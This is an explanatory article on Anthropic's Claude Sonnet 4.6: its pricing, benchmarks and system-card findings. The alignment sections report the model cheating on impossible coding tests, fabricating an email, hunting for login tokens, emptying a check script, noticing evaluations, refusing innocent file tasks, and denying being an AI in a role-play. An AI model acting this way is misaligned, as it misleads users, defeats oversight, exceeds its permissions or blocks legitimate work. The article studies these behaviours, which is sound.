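# Claude Sonnet 4.6: Anthropic's Mid-Tier Model of February 2026 and Its System Card

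## What was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and where did it stand among the models of 2026?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on 17 February 2026. Like other such models, it learned to continue and answer text by training on a very large body of text. It can also read images, write code and operate a computer through the screen. Claude is Anthropic's name for its family of models. The public uses them in an app, claude.ai, and developers build them into their own products through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

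The second word of a Claude model's name gives its tier, and the number gives its generation. Haiku is small, fast and cheap, Sonnet is in the middle, and in February 2026 Opus was the most capable and most expensive. Anthropic has since added a tier above Opus, called Fable. Abilities tend to reach the lower tiers quickly. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reported that the model was about as good at coding as a Sonnet model released five months earlier, at a third of the cost.

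Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and twelve days later presented Sonnet 4.6 as a model that "approaches Opus-level intelligence" at a lower price. The company still recommended Opus 4.6 for tasks that needed the deepest reasoning, such as restructuring a large body of code or coordinating several AI agents.

Most of what outsiders know about the model's behavior comes from its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model and its reasons for releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 is more than 130 pages long and covers the model's capabilities, its handling of harmful requests, its alignment (whether it acts in ways its developer and users did not intend), its safety when it works on its own, and its potential for catastrophic misuse. Anthropic corrected the card on 6 March, lowering two web-search scores by less than a point each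 after a better check found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Outside organizations ran some of the tests, but Anthropic ran the rest on a product it was about to sell, so outside measurements are especially valuable where they exist.

### What it cost

Anthropic bills developers by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. A million tokens come to roughly 750,000 words. Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million tokens of input (the text sent to the model) and $15 per million tokens of output (the text it returns), the same as Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25. Sonnet 4.6 was the default model in the app for free users and Pro subscribers.

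Sonnet 4.6 costs 40% less than Opus 4.6 for any mix of input and output tokens, because both of its rates are three-fifths of Opus's. A job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $4.50 on Sonnet 4.6 ($3 for input and $1.50 for output) and $7.50 on Opus 4.6 ($5 and $2.50). The write-ups that said Sonnet 4.6 was "one-fifth of the price" of the flagship were wrong.

At launch, Sonnet 4.6 cost more to use on long documents. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, was 200,000 tokens by default, and developers could extend it to a million in a beta version. *How Much Does Claude Sonnet 4.6 Really Cost?*, a guide from the software vendor Apidog, lists rates of $6 per million input tokens and $22.50 per million output tokens for any request above 200,000 tokens. If the million tokens in the example had been sent in requests above that size, the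 job would have cost $8.25. Opus carried the same markup, about double on input and 50% more on output according to *Anthropic Drops Long-Context Pricing*, so the same job would have cost $13.75 and Sonnet would still have been 40% cheaper.

The markup lasted 24 days. On 13 March, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* extended standard rates to the full million-token context window. Willison (2026) found this surprising because OpenAI and Google still charged extra for long prompts.

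Sonnet 4.6's lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because Anthropic bills the model's reasoning as output and it can reason at length. Once it uses two-thirds more tokens than Opus 4.6 on the same task, it costs at least as much. The number of tokens it uses depends a good deal on two settings.

### Thinking and effort

Sonnet 4.6 can write out its reasoning before it answers, which Anthropic calls thinking. The model launched with two ways to do this. In extended thinking, the older method, the developer sets a token budget for the reasoning. In adaptive thinking, the model decides whether to reason, and for how long, based on the difficulty of each request. It can also reason between steps, such as after opening a file and before editing one. *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business AWS, which resells Claude, says the adaptive method is reliably better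 than a fixed budget. Anthropic now plans to withdraw the fixed budget.

The effort setting steers how much of this goes on. Sonnet 4.6 has four levels:

| Effort | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Keeps reasoning to a minimum and skips it on simple tasks |
| Medium | Reasons moderately and may skip it on very simple questions |
| High (the default) | Almost always reasons, and at depth on complex tasks |
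| Max | Always reasons, with no limit on depth |

Later models have a fifth level, "extra high", between high and max. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in coding work, besides reasoning, effort affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets in a task before checking in with the user. At low effort, the model is more likely to ask for missing context than to use tokens looking for it.

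Sonnet 4.6 answered without thinking if a request left out the thinking setting, while the same request to its successor, Sonnet 5, turns on adaptive thinking and bills for the reasoning, which could surprise developers. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* explains that effort and thinking are also separate controls in the app, and users can combine them as they please. A test score for "Sonnet 4.6" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which settings were used.

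### Training, and when its knowledge stops

Anthropic describes the training data only in outline and gives no figure for the model's size or the computing power used to train it. The system card lists public web pages up to May 2025, private data from third parties, material from data-labeling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic's web crawler follows site owners' instructions for crawlers and does not access pages that require a login. After collecting the data, Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered it.

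Training on that mix is called pretraining. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) names two of the post-training methods in a summary on its Transparency Hub. One is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI system rates the model's answers in place of humans. The other is training in character traits drawn from Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The Hub's entry for Opus 4.6 also lists human feedback. Neither list is presented as complete, so the omission for Sonnet may not reflect a difference in training.

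Anthropic has published three different dates for the end of the model's knowledge. The card gives May 2025 as the limit for public web data, and the Hub gives the same month as the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". But on launch day the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, reported a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025, compared with May 2025 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, still gives August 2025 as the reliable cutoff, and January 2026 as the end of the training data. Anthropic's help page for app users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, instead gives August 2025 as the end of the training data.

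The cutoff dates given for Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ partly because "cutoff" has two meanings. Anthropic's *Models overview* separates the reliable knowledge cutoff, August 2025, from the training data cutoff, January 2026, which marks the end of the broader range of data. People keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so a model can have seen some text from January 2026 and still have patchy knowledge of events after August 2025.

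It doesn't account for May, because the Hub defines its date in nearly the same words that the documentation uses for August. The most likely explanation is that the May date was carried over from earlier models. The Hub also gives May 2025 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and for Opus 4.6 that matches the figure Willison reported. The sentence in the card could still be correct if read narrowly, since it ties May only to the public web and the other sources may run later, but then it is hard to see where three more months of reliable general knowledge came from. August 2025 is the better date to use, though only Anthropic could confirm it. The date also matters somewhat for the test results, because Anthropic concedes in the card that answers online before the cutoff may have been in the training data.

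### The competition in early 2026

Anthropic's system card describes Sonnet 4.6 as "not a frontier model", meaning one that does not broadly advance the state of the art in the industry. Anthropic gives this as its reason for testing the model in somewhat less detail than Opus 4.6. It released both models under the same safeguards, ASL-3. Anthropic did not present Sonnet 4.6 as its own best model either, though the model outperformed the more expensive Opus 4.6 on a few specific measures.

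The system card's summary table includes two rival models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All six models in the table had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, between 76% and 81%.

OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-5.3, but Anthropic left it out of the card's comparison of safety behavior across developers because it was not yet available on OpenAI's API. By 13 March, less than a month after the card came out, both rival models in Anthropic's table had newer versions on sale, and Willison's comparison of long-prompt prices that day used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any claim about how Sonnet 4.6 compared with other companies' models therefore holds for mid-February 2026 at most.

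### Successors

Sonnet 4.6 was Anthropic's newest Sonnet for four and a half months, until Sonnet 5 became the default for free and Pro users on 30 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* announcement reported substantial gains over Sonnet 4.6 in reasoning, tool use, coding and knowledge work, and performance close to that of Opus 4.8, a newer flagship. Early testers found that Sonnet 5 finished complex tasks that earlier Sonnets had left incomplete. Anthropic also reported fewer fabricated facts, less flattery of users and better resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

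Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 nonetheless rates the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The two findings are compatible because risk depends on a model's capabilities as well as on how often it misbehaves. The price fell from $3 and $15 to $2 and $10. Anthropic had planned to restore the old price on 1 September but dropped that plan in August.

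Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September at the same price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), it produces output at least 30% faster than Sonnet 5 and costs up to 30% less per task, because it typically needs far fewer tokens. It scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work at the command line, where Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% at twice the price per token. Because Sonnet 5.5 is more capable, it has tighter restrictions, and the riskier cybersecurity requests now go to Sonnet 5 instead. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Sonnet 5.5* that the model also took over the free tier of the app.

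Sonnet 4.6 is still available in early December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as active, with retirement no sooner than 17 February 2027, exactly a year after its release. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. The documentation labels Sonnet 4.6 "legacy", meaning it will get no more updates and Anthropic may start to phase it out. Other companies set their own timetables, and GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would drop the model from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September, except for individual subscribers on annual plans.

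Sonnet 4.6 still costs $3 and $15, 50% more than Sonnet 5.5, which makes it an odd choice for new customers. Existing customers were slow to leave. Willison (2026) cites July figures from Ramp, which estimates the use of AI models from the billing data of 70,000 companies. Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 8.3% of spending on Anthropic's models that month, second only to Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5, in its first full month, accounted for 3.6%. Developers have to retest their products when they switch models, which may explain much of the delay.

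The strongest public models of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

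## How good was it at coding, computer use and office work?

Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4.6 came close to Opus 4.6 depended mostly on four test results. Anthropic ran the first three tests. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, ran the fourth with Anthropic before the release and reported it in *Claude Sonnet 4.6 - New leader in GDPval-AA* (2026).

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
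|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 79.6% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding) | 59.1% | 65.4% | 51.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 72.5% | 72.7% | 61.4% |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 1633 | 1606 | 1276 |

The percentages are shares of tasks completed. The GDPval-AA figures are ratings like those of chess players.

### Coding

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that human engineers have confirmed to be solvable. The model has to change the code to fix each problem, and automated tests check the result. Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.2 points (six problems) below Opus 4.6 and only 12 problems above Sonnet 4.5, so by February 2026 the test barely separated these models. Anthropic raised Sonnet 4.6's score to 80.2%, closing half the gap to Opus, with a prompt that told it, among other things, to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write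 its own tests first.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists lower scores and a wider gap between Sonnet 4.6 (75%) and Opus 4.6 (79%).

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks at the command line, where the user types commands instead of clicking. Anthropic ran each task five times, with Sonnet's thinking switched off, and Opus scored six points higher. Outside results differ sharply. Epoch AI lists 53% for Sonnet and 80% for Opus, but Artificial Analysis found Sonnet ahead, 53% to 46%, on its own version of the benchmark (*Claude Sonnet 4.6: Everything You Need to Know*, 2026).

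Sonnet's score is nearly the same across the three testers, while Opus's ranges from 46% to 80%. The testers probably used different tasks and different harnesses (the programs that pass a model's commands to the machine and return the output), and both affect scores. Any one of these scores is therefore not enough to choose between the two models for command-line work.

### Computer use

OSWorld-Verified tests how well a model can use a mouse and keyboard to edit documents, browse the web or manage files on a simulated Linux computer. Anthropic allowed up to 100 actions per task and averaged five runs. Sonnet 4.6 essentially tied with Opus 4.6 and beat Sonnet 4.5 by 11 points, a much bigger gain than on SWE-bench.

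Anthropic also published a chart of its Sonnet models' progress over sixteen months, from scores in the teens in October 2024 to the low 70s. It tested models before Sonnet 4.5 on the original OSWorld, and Sonnet 4.5 and later models on OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 revision that changed tasks, grading and infrastructure. Some of the rise up to Sonnet 4.5 could therefore come from the revision, but the rise from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 could not, because both were tested on the same version. Anthropic explains the change of test under the chart in its announcement, though the caption of the similar chart in the system card mentions only OSWorld-Verified.

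Results were similar on WebArena, which sets tasks on working copies of online shops, content-management systems and other kinds of website. Sonnet 4.6 completed 65.6%, Opus 4.6 68.0% and Sonnet 4.5 58.5%. On WebArena-Verified, a version in which researchers rechecked every task and answer, Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 on the full set. Anthropic ran these tests too. Neither Epoch AI's page on the model nor Artificial Analysis's launch reports include an OSWorld score, so the near-tie with Opus on that test still needs an outside check. Anthropic acknowledges that the model "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans" at using computers.

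### Office work

GDPval-AA uses 220 tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. The model has to produce professional work, such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or report, and can run code and browse the web. A judge then picks the better of two models' work on the same task, without knowing which model produced which. In early 2026 the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the rating measures what an AI model prefers, which may differ from what a client would accept.

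Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, and the difference between two Elo ratings gives an expected win rate. A model rated D points above another should win this share of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Sonnet 4.6 was 27 points ahead of Opus 4.6, which implies that it would win about 54% of comparisons between the two (1 / (1 + 10^(−27/400)) = 1 / 1.856), compared with 50% if they were equal.

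The formula assumes the standard scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Artificial Analysis didn't state its scale at launch, but the win rates it published are consistent with this one. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Opus 4.6 "nearly 150 points" ahead of GPT-5.2 and gave its win rate as about 70%, which matches the formula. The formula gives 89% for the 357-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, and Artificial Analysis reported "over 85%".

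Sonnet 4.6's rating also fell within the 95% confidence interval of Opus 4.6's. The 54% could easily be chance, so it is fairer to describe Sonnet 4.6 as level with Opus 4.6 than ahead of it. The improvement over Sonnet 4.5 is far too large to be chance.

Artificial Analysis now lists the model's GDPval-AA rating as 1243, but this rating comes from a later version of the test and can't be compared with the earlier 1633. The later version uses a panel of three AI judges and a different reference point, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

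Results on finance tests were mixed. Vals AI, an outside evaluator, tested how well the models research public companies' official filings. Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 60.1%. Opus scored higher on Anthropic's own set of about 50 analyst tasks, most of which involve spreadsheets. Anthropic notes that no third party has validated that set and that the output may need human review before use.

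Sonnet 4.6 was close to Opus but still unreliable at long office jobs. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on 75 healthcare workflows with detailed policies to follow. Sonnet 4.6 got 26.2% right on the first attempt, and Opus 4.6 had the best result of any model, at 28.0%.

### Where Opus 4.6 stayed ahead

Opus 4.6 had a clearer lead on tests of hard reasoning and recall. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees two or three examples of a grid changed by a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the test, keeps the puzzles private so models can't memorize them. Opus scored 68.8% at maximum effort and Sonnet 58.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, Opus led 40.0% to 33.2% without tools and 53.0% to 49.0% with web search and code.

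OpenRCA is closer to everyday engineering. It contains 335 software failures from telecom, banking and online-shopping systems, and the model has to search logs and other records to find which component failed, when and why. Opus found the full answer in 34.9% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 27.9% and Sonnet 4.5 in 12.9%.

Epoch AI's figures show the same pattern in factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 36% and Opus 4.6 scored 47%.

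Sonnet scored lower than Opus on one test of very long documents and higher on another. In the first, the model is given a conversation of up to a million tokens containing several near-identical requests, and has to retrieve, say, the fourth poem on a given topic. Opus scored 76.0 and Sonnet 65.8 at maximum effort. In the second, the model has to trace connections through a huge network of links, and Sonnet scored 73.8 to Opus's 38.7. Many of the longest problems in both tests exceed the million-token limit of Anthropic's public API, so customers could not reproduce those scores.

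Sonnet 4.6 was also weaker outside the major languages. On a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, it scored 92.9% in English but averaged 83.8% in the twelve languages with the least available text, and scored 76.7% in Igbo. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89.4% in the same twelve languages.

### More effort did not always help

Most of Anthropic's published scores come from the maximum effort setting, which doesn't always give the best results. At high effort, Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, two points more than at max, and 27.9% on OpenRCA, against 26.4% at max. These differences are small enough to be noise, so they don't prove that extra reasoning did harm, but they show that a customer could pay for it without getting better results.

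The same thing happened to Opus 4.6, and it distorts the comparison on MCP-Atlas, which tests how well a model finds and combines outside software tools. Anthropic's summary table puts Sonnet ahead, 61.3% to 59.5%, but Opus scored 62.7% at high effort.

On other tests, the extra reasoning improved scores. Sonnet 4.6's score on Vals AI's finance test rose from 61.4% at high effort to 63.3% at max. On the 42-language test, it scored about seven points higher with adaptive thinking at max effort than with thinking off.

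### The corrected web-search scores

The two scores that Anthropic corrected in March come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A model with live web access can come across pages that give away the test's answers.

Anthropic's improved check for such answers flagged nine more from Sonnet 4.6 working alone. Anthropic marked all nine wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic also tested a team setup, in which one copy of the model assigns research to others. The check flagged 11 answers there. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, and the model still got five right. The score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, a loss of seven questions. The rerun accounts for only six of them, and Anthropic doesn't explain the seventh.

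Anthropic refers readers to an engineering post on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in BrowseComp. The changelog gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.6 recognized the test in any of the flagged cases or simply came across a leaked answer.

The correction changes little because Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's scores at the same time, from 83.97% to 83.73% alone and from 86.81% to 86.57% as a team. Opus kept a lead of almost ten points working alone, which contradicts the claim in the finance section of Sonnet's system card that Sonnet 4.6 is state of the art on BrowseComp.

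The token budget affected the score far more than the leaks did. Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.69% when it could use a million tokens per question, 69.67% with three million and 74.01% with ten million. Anthropic rechecked only the ten-million-token score. The first two million extra tokens added about five points, and the next seven million added slightly more than four.

### What users preferred

Anthropic reported that in early testing in Claude Code, its coding tool, users preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5, the flagship model of November 2025, 59% of the time. The announcement gives no preference figure for Opus 4.6.

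Users said that the new model read more of the existing code before changing it, followed instructions better and was less likely to claim success falsely. The figures are useful because SWE-bench doesn't measure these things well, but they are hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't disclose how many people took part, how it chose them, what tasks they did, or whether they knew which model they were using. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error on the 59% would be about ten points either way, so the two models might be equal, while with 1,000 it would be about three points and the preference would be real.

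ITPro's *Anthropic promises ‘Opus-level’ reasoning with new Claude Sonnet 4.6 model* attributed the 70% figure to "real-world testing" and did not name the model that users had compared with Sonnet 4.6.

### Independent measurements and the cost of a task

Two independent indexes, each combining many tests, put Sonnet 4.6 just behind Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis gave it 51 points, compared with 53 for Opus 4.6 and 43 for Sonnet 4.5. On Epoch AI's separate scale, it scored 153 and Opus 4.6 scored 156, which made Sonnet 4.6 the fourth-best of the 160 models Epoch tracked at the time. METR measures how long a task AI agents can handle, but the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May 2026, includes Opus 4.6 and not Sonnet 4.6. METR says it can't cover every release.

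In outside tests, Sonnet 4.6 used more tokens than Opus, which reduced or eliminated the savings from its 40% lower price. On GDPval-AA, Sonnet used 280 million tokens to Opus's 160 million, or 75% more, and the full run cost slightly more than with Opus. On the Artificial Analysis index, Sonnet used 28% more output tokens but cost 16% less.

Two academic benchmarks found bigger savings. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran AI agents three times on each task and counted the tasks they completed all three times. Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 70.8%, but Sonnet took less than half as long. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) compared Sonnet 4.6 with the later Opus 4.7 on 40 tasks for personal assistants. The two used almost the same number of tokens, so Sonnet was much cheaper, but it was slower and scored 69 to Opus's 77. Sonnet 4.6 had drafted the tasks for that benchmark, and each model tried each task only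 once.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus | Saving with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGE-Claw, per task | $3.98 | $6.55 (Opus 4.7) | 39% |
| Claw-Eval, per run | $0.47 | $0.63 (Opus 4.6) | 25% |
| Artificial Analysis index, full run | $2,088 | $2,486 (Opus 4.6) | 16% |
| ARC-AGI-2, per task | $2.72 | About the same (Opus 4.6) | About none |
| GDPval-AA, full run | Slightly more than Opus | Slightly less than Sonnet (Opus 4.6) | None |

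The ARC-AGI-2 figure comes from posts that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Gives You Flexibility*. In one, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who had expected Sonnet to be cheaper, suggested that the model reasons on very hard problems until it has nearly used up its allowance. The last three rows of the table come from runs at maximum effort, so developers who chose a lower setting probably saved more.

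Customers moving up from Sonnet 4.5 could also face unexpectedly high bills. The price per token was unchanged, but running the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort cost $2,088, almost three times as much as with Sonnet 4.5 (about $733). Token use rose again with Sonnet 5, which used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Other companies offered better value on some of these tests. In Claw-Eval, a task solved in all three attempts cost $2.06 with Sonnet 4.6, $0.58 with the Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo and $0.31 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, though GLM solved fewer tasks reliably. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro soon led the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, at less than half the cost of Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

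### When to choose it over Opus

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, advised most people with access to Opus 4.6 to stick with it, partly so they wouldn't spend time choosing. Mowshowitz made exceptions for computer use, where Sonnet seemed "outright superior", and for large volumes of work that Sonnet was known to handle well. The first exception is stronger than the OSWorld scores support, since they show a tie. The second is easier to defend, as long as the developer measures cost per finished task.

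The users Mowshowitz quotes were divided, and they are not a representative sample because they volunteered their opinions online. Petr Baudis used Sonnet for about 90% of tasks over five days and barely noticed a difference from Opus. Ed Hendel, whose company runs an AI case manager that talks to people by phone, found that with thinking off, Sonnet began answering as quickly as the small Haiku 4.5. Several people liked having Opus delegate searches and other simple jobs to Sonnet.

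The complaints were mostly about wasted effort. One user watched the model work on a bug for about ten minutes, canceled the run, and got a two-line fix straight away. Another found that it floundered for so long on some tasks that it saved no time compared with Opus. A third reported that it kept "simplifying" mathematical proofs by inserting a placeholder for the missing step. For such users, the discount was too small to matter, and one said the price would have to fall to a third before Sonnet was worth choosing over Opus.

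## What did the tests of its alignment and welfare find?

Anthropic's main test of Sonnet 4.6's alignment was an automated behavioral audit, in which one AI model stages scenarios for another and grades how it behaves. Anthropic used about 820 scenario instructions, each describing a potentially concerning situation, and ran each four times. A version of Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training carried out the investigations. It could write the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and the user's messages, make up tools and their output, and go back to try a different approach.

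The same version of Opus 4.5 scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on about 30 traits, such as deception of users, flattery and self-preservation. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on these scenarios.

Sonnet 4.6 scored better than any earlier Claude model on measures of cooperation with misuse, obedience to harmful system prompts, ignoring explicit constraints, and overall misaligned behavior. Anthropic wrote that it "appeared to be our safest model yet" on broader measures of deception, sabotage and power-seeking. It refused harmless requests less often than Sonnet 4.5 but more often than Opus 4.6.

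These scores are averages, which can hide a rare but serious failure. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that the audit is certain to miss some very rare failures, and that its scores don't reliably distinguish erratic behavior from a consistent hidden aim. Anthropic had tested the audit on models it deliberately trained to be dangerous. The audit identified them, but only with a human reviewer, because some had scores similar to those of models that were merely unreliable.

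Anthropic called Sonnet 4.6 "warm", but some users found it the opposite. Mowshowitz reports that others worried warmth meant flattery. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that in the audit the model was only slightly warmer than Sonnet 4.5, less warm than Opus 4.6, and less sycophantic than any earlier model. Thomas guessed that one colleague had casually chosen the word for the system card and another had copied it into the launch announcement.

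### How it compared with other developers' models

Anthropic also ran Petri 2.0, a smaller, open-source version of the audit that works on any company's models. Three judges from different developers scored each of the 362 investigations per model, which reduces the risk that a Claude judge would favor Claude. Sonnet 4.6 did better on all five main measures than Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

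Results from a later benchmark, *AM-Bench* (2026), are consistent with these findings. It puts AI agents in difficult dilemmas and checks what they do and how they reason about it. Sonnet 4.6 acted in a misaligned way 0.2% of the time, compared with 7% for Sonnet 4.5 and more than 50% for Google's small Gemini 3 Flash.

### A lighter assessment of a model that can spot tests

Anthropic also did lighter alignment testing on Sonnet 4.6, partly because it had trained the model in much the same way as Opus 4.6. It left out interpretability work, which examines a model's internal activity instead of its output. It also didn't arrange an in-depth outside assessment of alignment, partly because Anthropic or the potential assessors wanted to focus on more advanced models. The case for Sonnet 4.6 therefore rests partly on tests of Opus 4.6, which the UK AI Security Institute had assessed.

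The reliance on evidence from Opus 4.6 matters most for evaluation awareness. In the Petri runs, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.2 out of 10 for saying that it might be in a test. Anthropic thinks the model can probably recognize tests more often than it says so, but doesn't believe this hides any important safety problem. It bases that view on Sonnet's behavior in early use and on interpretability work on Opus 4.6, which suggested that awareness of being tested made Opus behave only modestly better.

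More realistic audits of Sonnet 4.6 found more bad behavior. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the investigator draft four versions of each move, revise each twice using criticism from a copy of Sonnet 4.6, and use the version the copy rated most realistic. To measure realism, they showed Sonnet 4.6 an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. It picked the audit 10% of the time before the change and 26% after. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time.

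In a variant of the audits with more rounds of revision, the average score for concerning behavior rose from about 1.9 to 2.6 out of 10. In most of the new failures, Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm that was part of routine work or that a user led up to gradually, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. In the ordinary audits, the investigator tended to state the harm openly, and Sonnet refused.

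This doesn't prove that Sonnet 4.6 behaves well only when it suspects a test, because the realistic audits were also subtler and may have been harder. Either way, the standard audit probably understates how often the model helps with harm that isn't stated explicitly.

### Over-eagerness and cheating

The clearest exception to the good results was over-eagerness, which means getting around an obstacle with an unapproved action instead of asking the user. Anthropic tested for this in computer use through a graphical interface (GUI) by altering tasks so that they were impossible to complete as intended. Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more likely than earlier models to use an unapproved workaround. For example, when asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one with made-up contents and sent it.

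A system prompt discouraging this behavior easily curbed it in Sonnet 4.6, though the same approach had failed with Opus 4.6.

Prompting worked less well against reward hacking, which means following the literal wording of a task while missing its purpose. The two problems overlap, but *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can exceed its authority even with no reward to game. Anthropic gave the models impossible coding tasks and counted how often they cheated instead of giving up. It then repeated the experiment with a prompt that told them not to tailor code to the tests and to report unreasonable tasks.

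| Model | Cheated with minimal instructions | Cheated when told not to | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% | 30% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | 62% |

Of these three models, Sonnet 4.6 cheated the least when given no instruction against cheating and the most when told not to cheat. Anthropic gives no margins of error for these rates, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, its description of Sonnet 4.6 as "more steerable" applies to over-eagerness in GUI work, not to cheating on code, so developers need to test their instructions in the setting where they will use them.

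Sonnet 4.6 did well on coding tasks that were possible to complete. Across more than a hundred realistic scenarios run by Anthropic, it was better than both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at checking its work and avoiding destructive actions. It still relied too heavily on notes left in the code, and sometimes accepted a nonsensical "bug investigation" file without looking at the code itself.

Sonnet 4.6 was sometimes over-eager when Anthropic's staff used it in their own work. An AI monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code. In one case, when asked to fetch Slack messages, Sonnet 4.6 searched the computer for login tokens, including a key to decrypt cookies. In another, it got past a formatting check by replacing the checking script with an empty one. The worst cases were less serious than those from Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff had also used Sonnet less. Anthropic found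 no sign that the model was pursuing anything other than the task.

### Two tests of harmful computer use

Anthropic tested whether Sonnet 4.6 would carry out malicious tasks on a computer, such as spying on people, spreading harmful content or running large-scale abuse. It refused 99.38% of the time, compared with 88.34% for Opus 4.6 and 86.08% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the model refused all but one request in 224 attempts, but that would be a rate of 99.55%. One failure in about 160 attempts would give 99.38%, so Anthropic may have left some attempts out of the count.

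Sonnet 4.6 made a much worse impression in a second, smaller test. In simple GUI environments built by an AI investigator, it completed spreadsheet work that clearly served hacking, organ theft and human trafficking. It would refuse the same tasks outside a GUI. It also refused some innocent requests, such as handling a company's password-protected personnel files, even when the user supplied the password.

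The two results are compatible if the tests differ in where the harm lies. A request to spy on someone is openly harmful, but a request to sort spreadsheet rows looks harmless unless the model reads the contents and connects them to a crime while finding the right cells. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, but other evidence supports it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested computer-use agents with innocent-sounding instructions that were dangerous in context. On 79 of its 300 tasks, both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 acted unsafely in all three runs. The behavioral audit of Sonnet 4.6 also found that, within programming tasks, the model sometimes helped with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

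The 99.38% is therefore best read as a refusal rate for fairly open requests. Anthropic published no rate for the second test, so readers can't tell how often the model misses less open requests.

### Honesty about itself and its maker

Anthropic's policy is that Claude shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Sonnet 4.6 occasionally broke this rule when a system prompt told it to play a human and never drop the role. In one transcript, it played a man named Alex on a chat platform. The user asked whether Alex was a bot, and the model answered that it was real and liked hiking and cooking.

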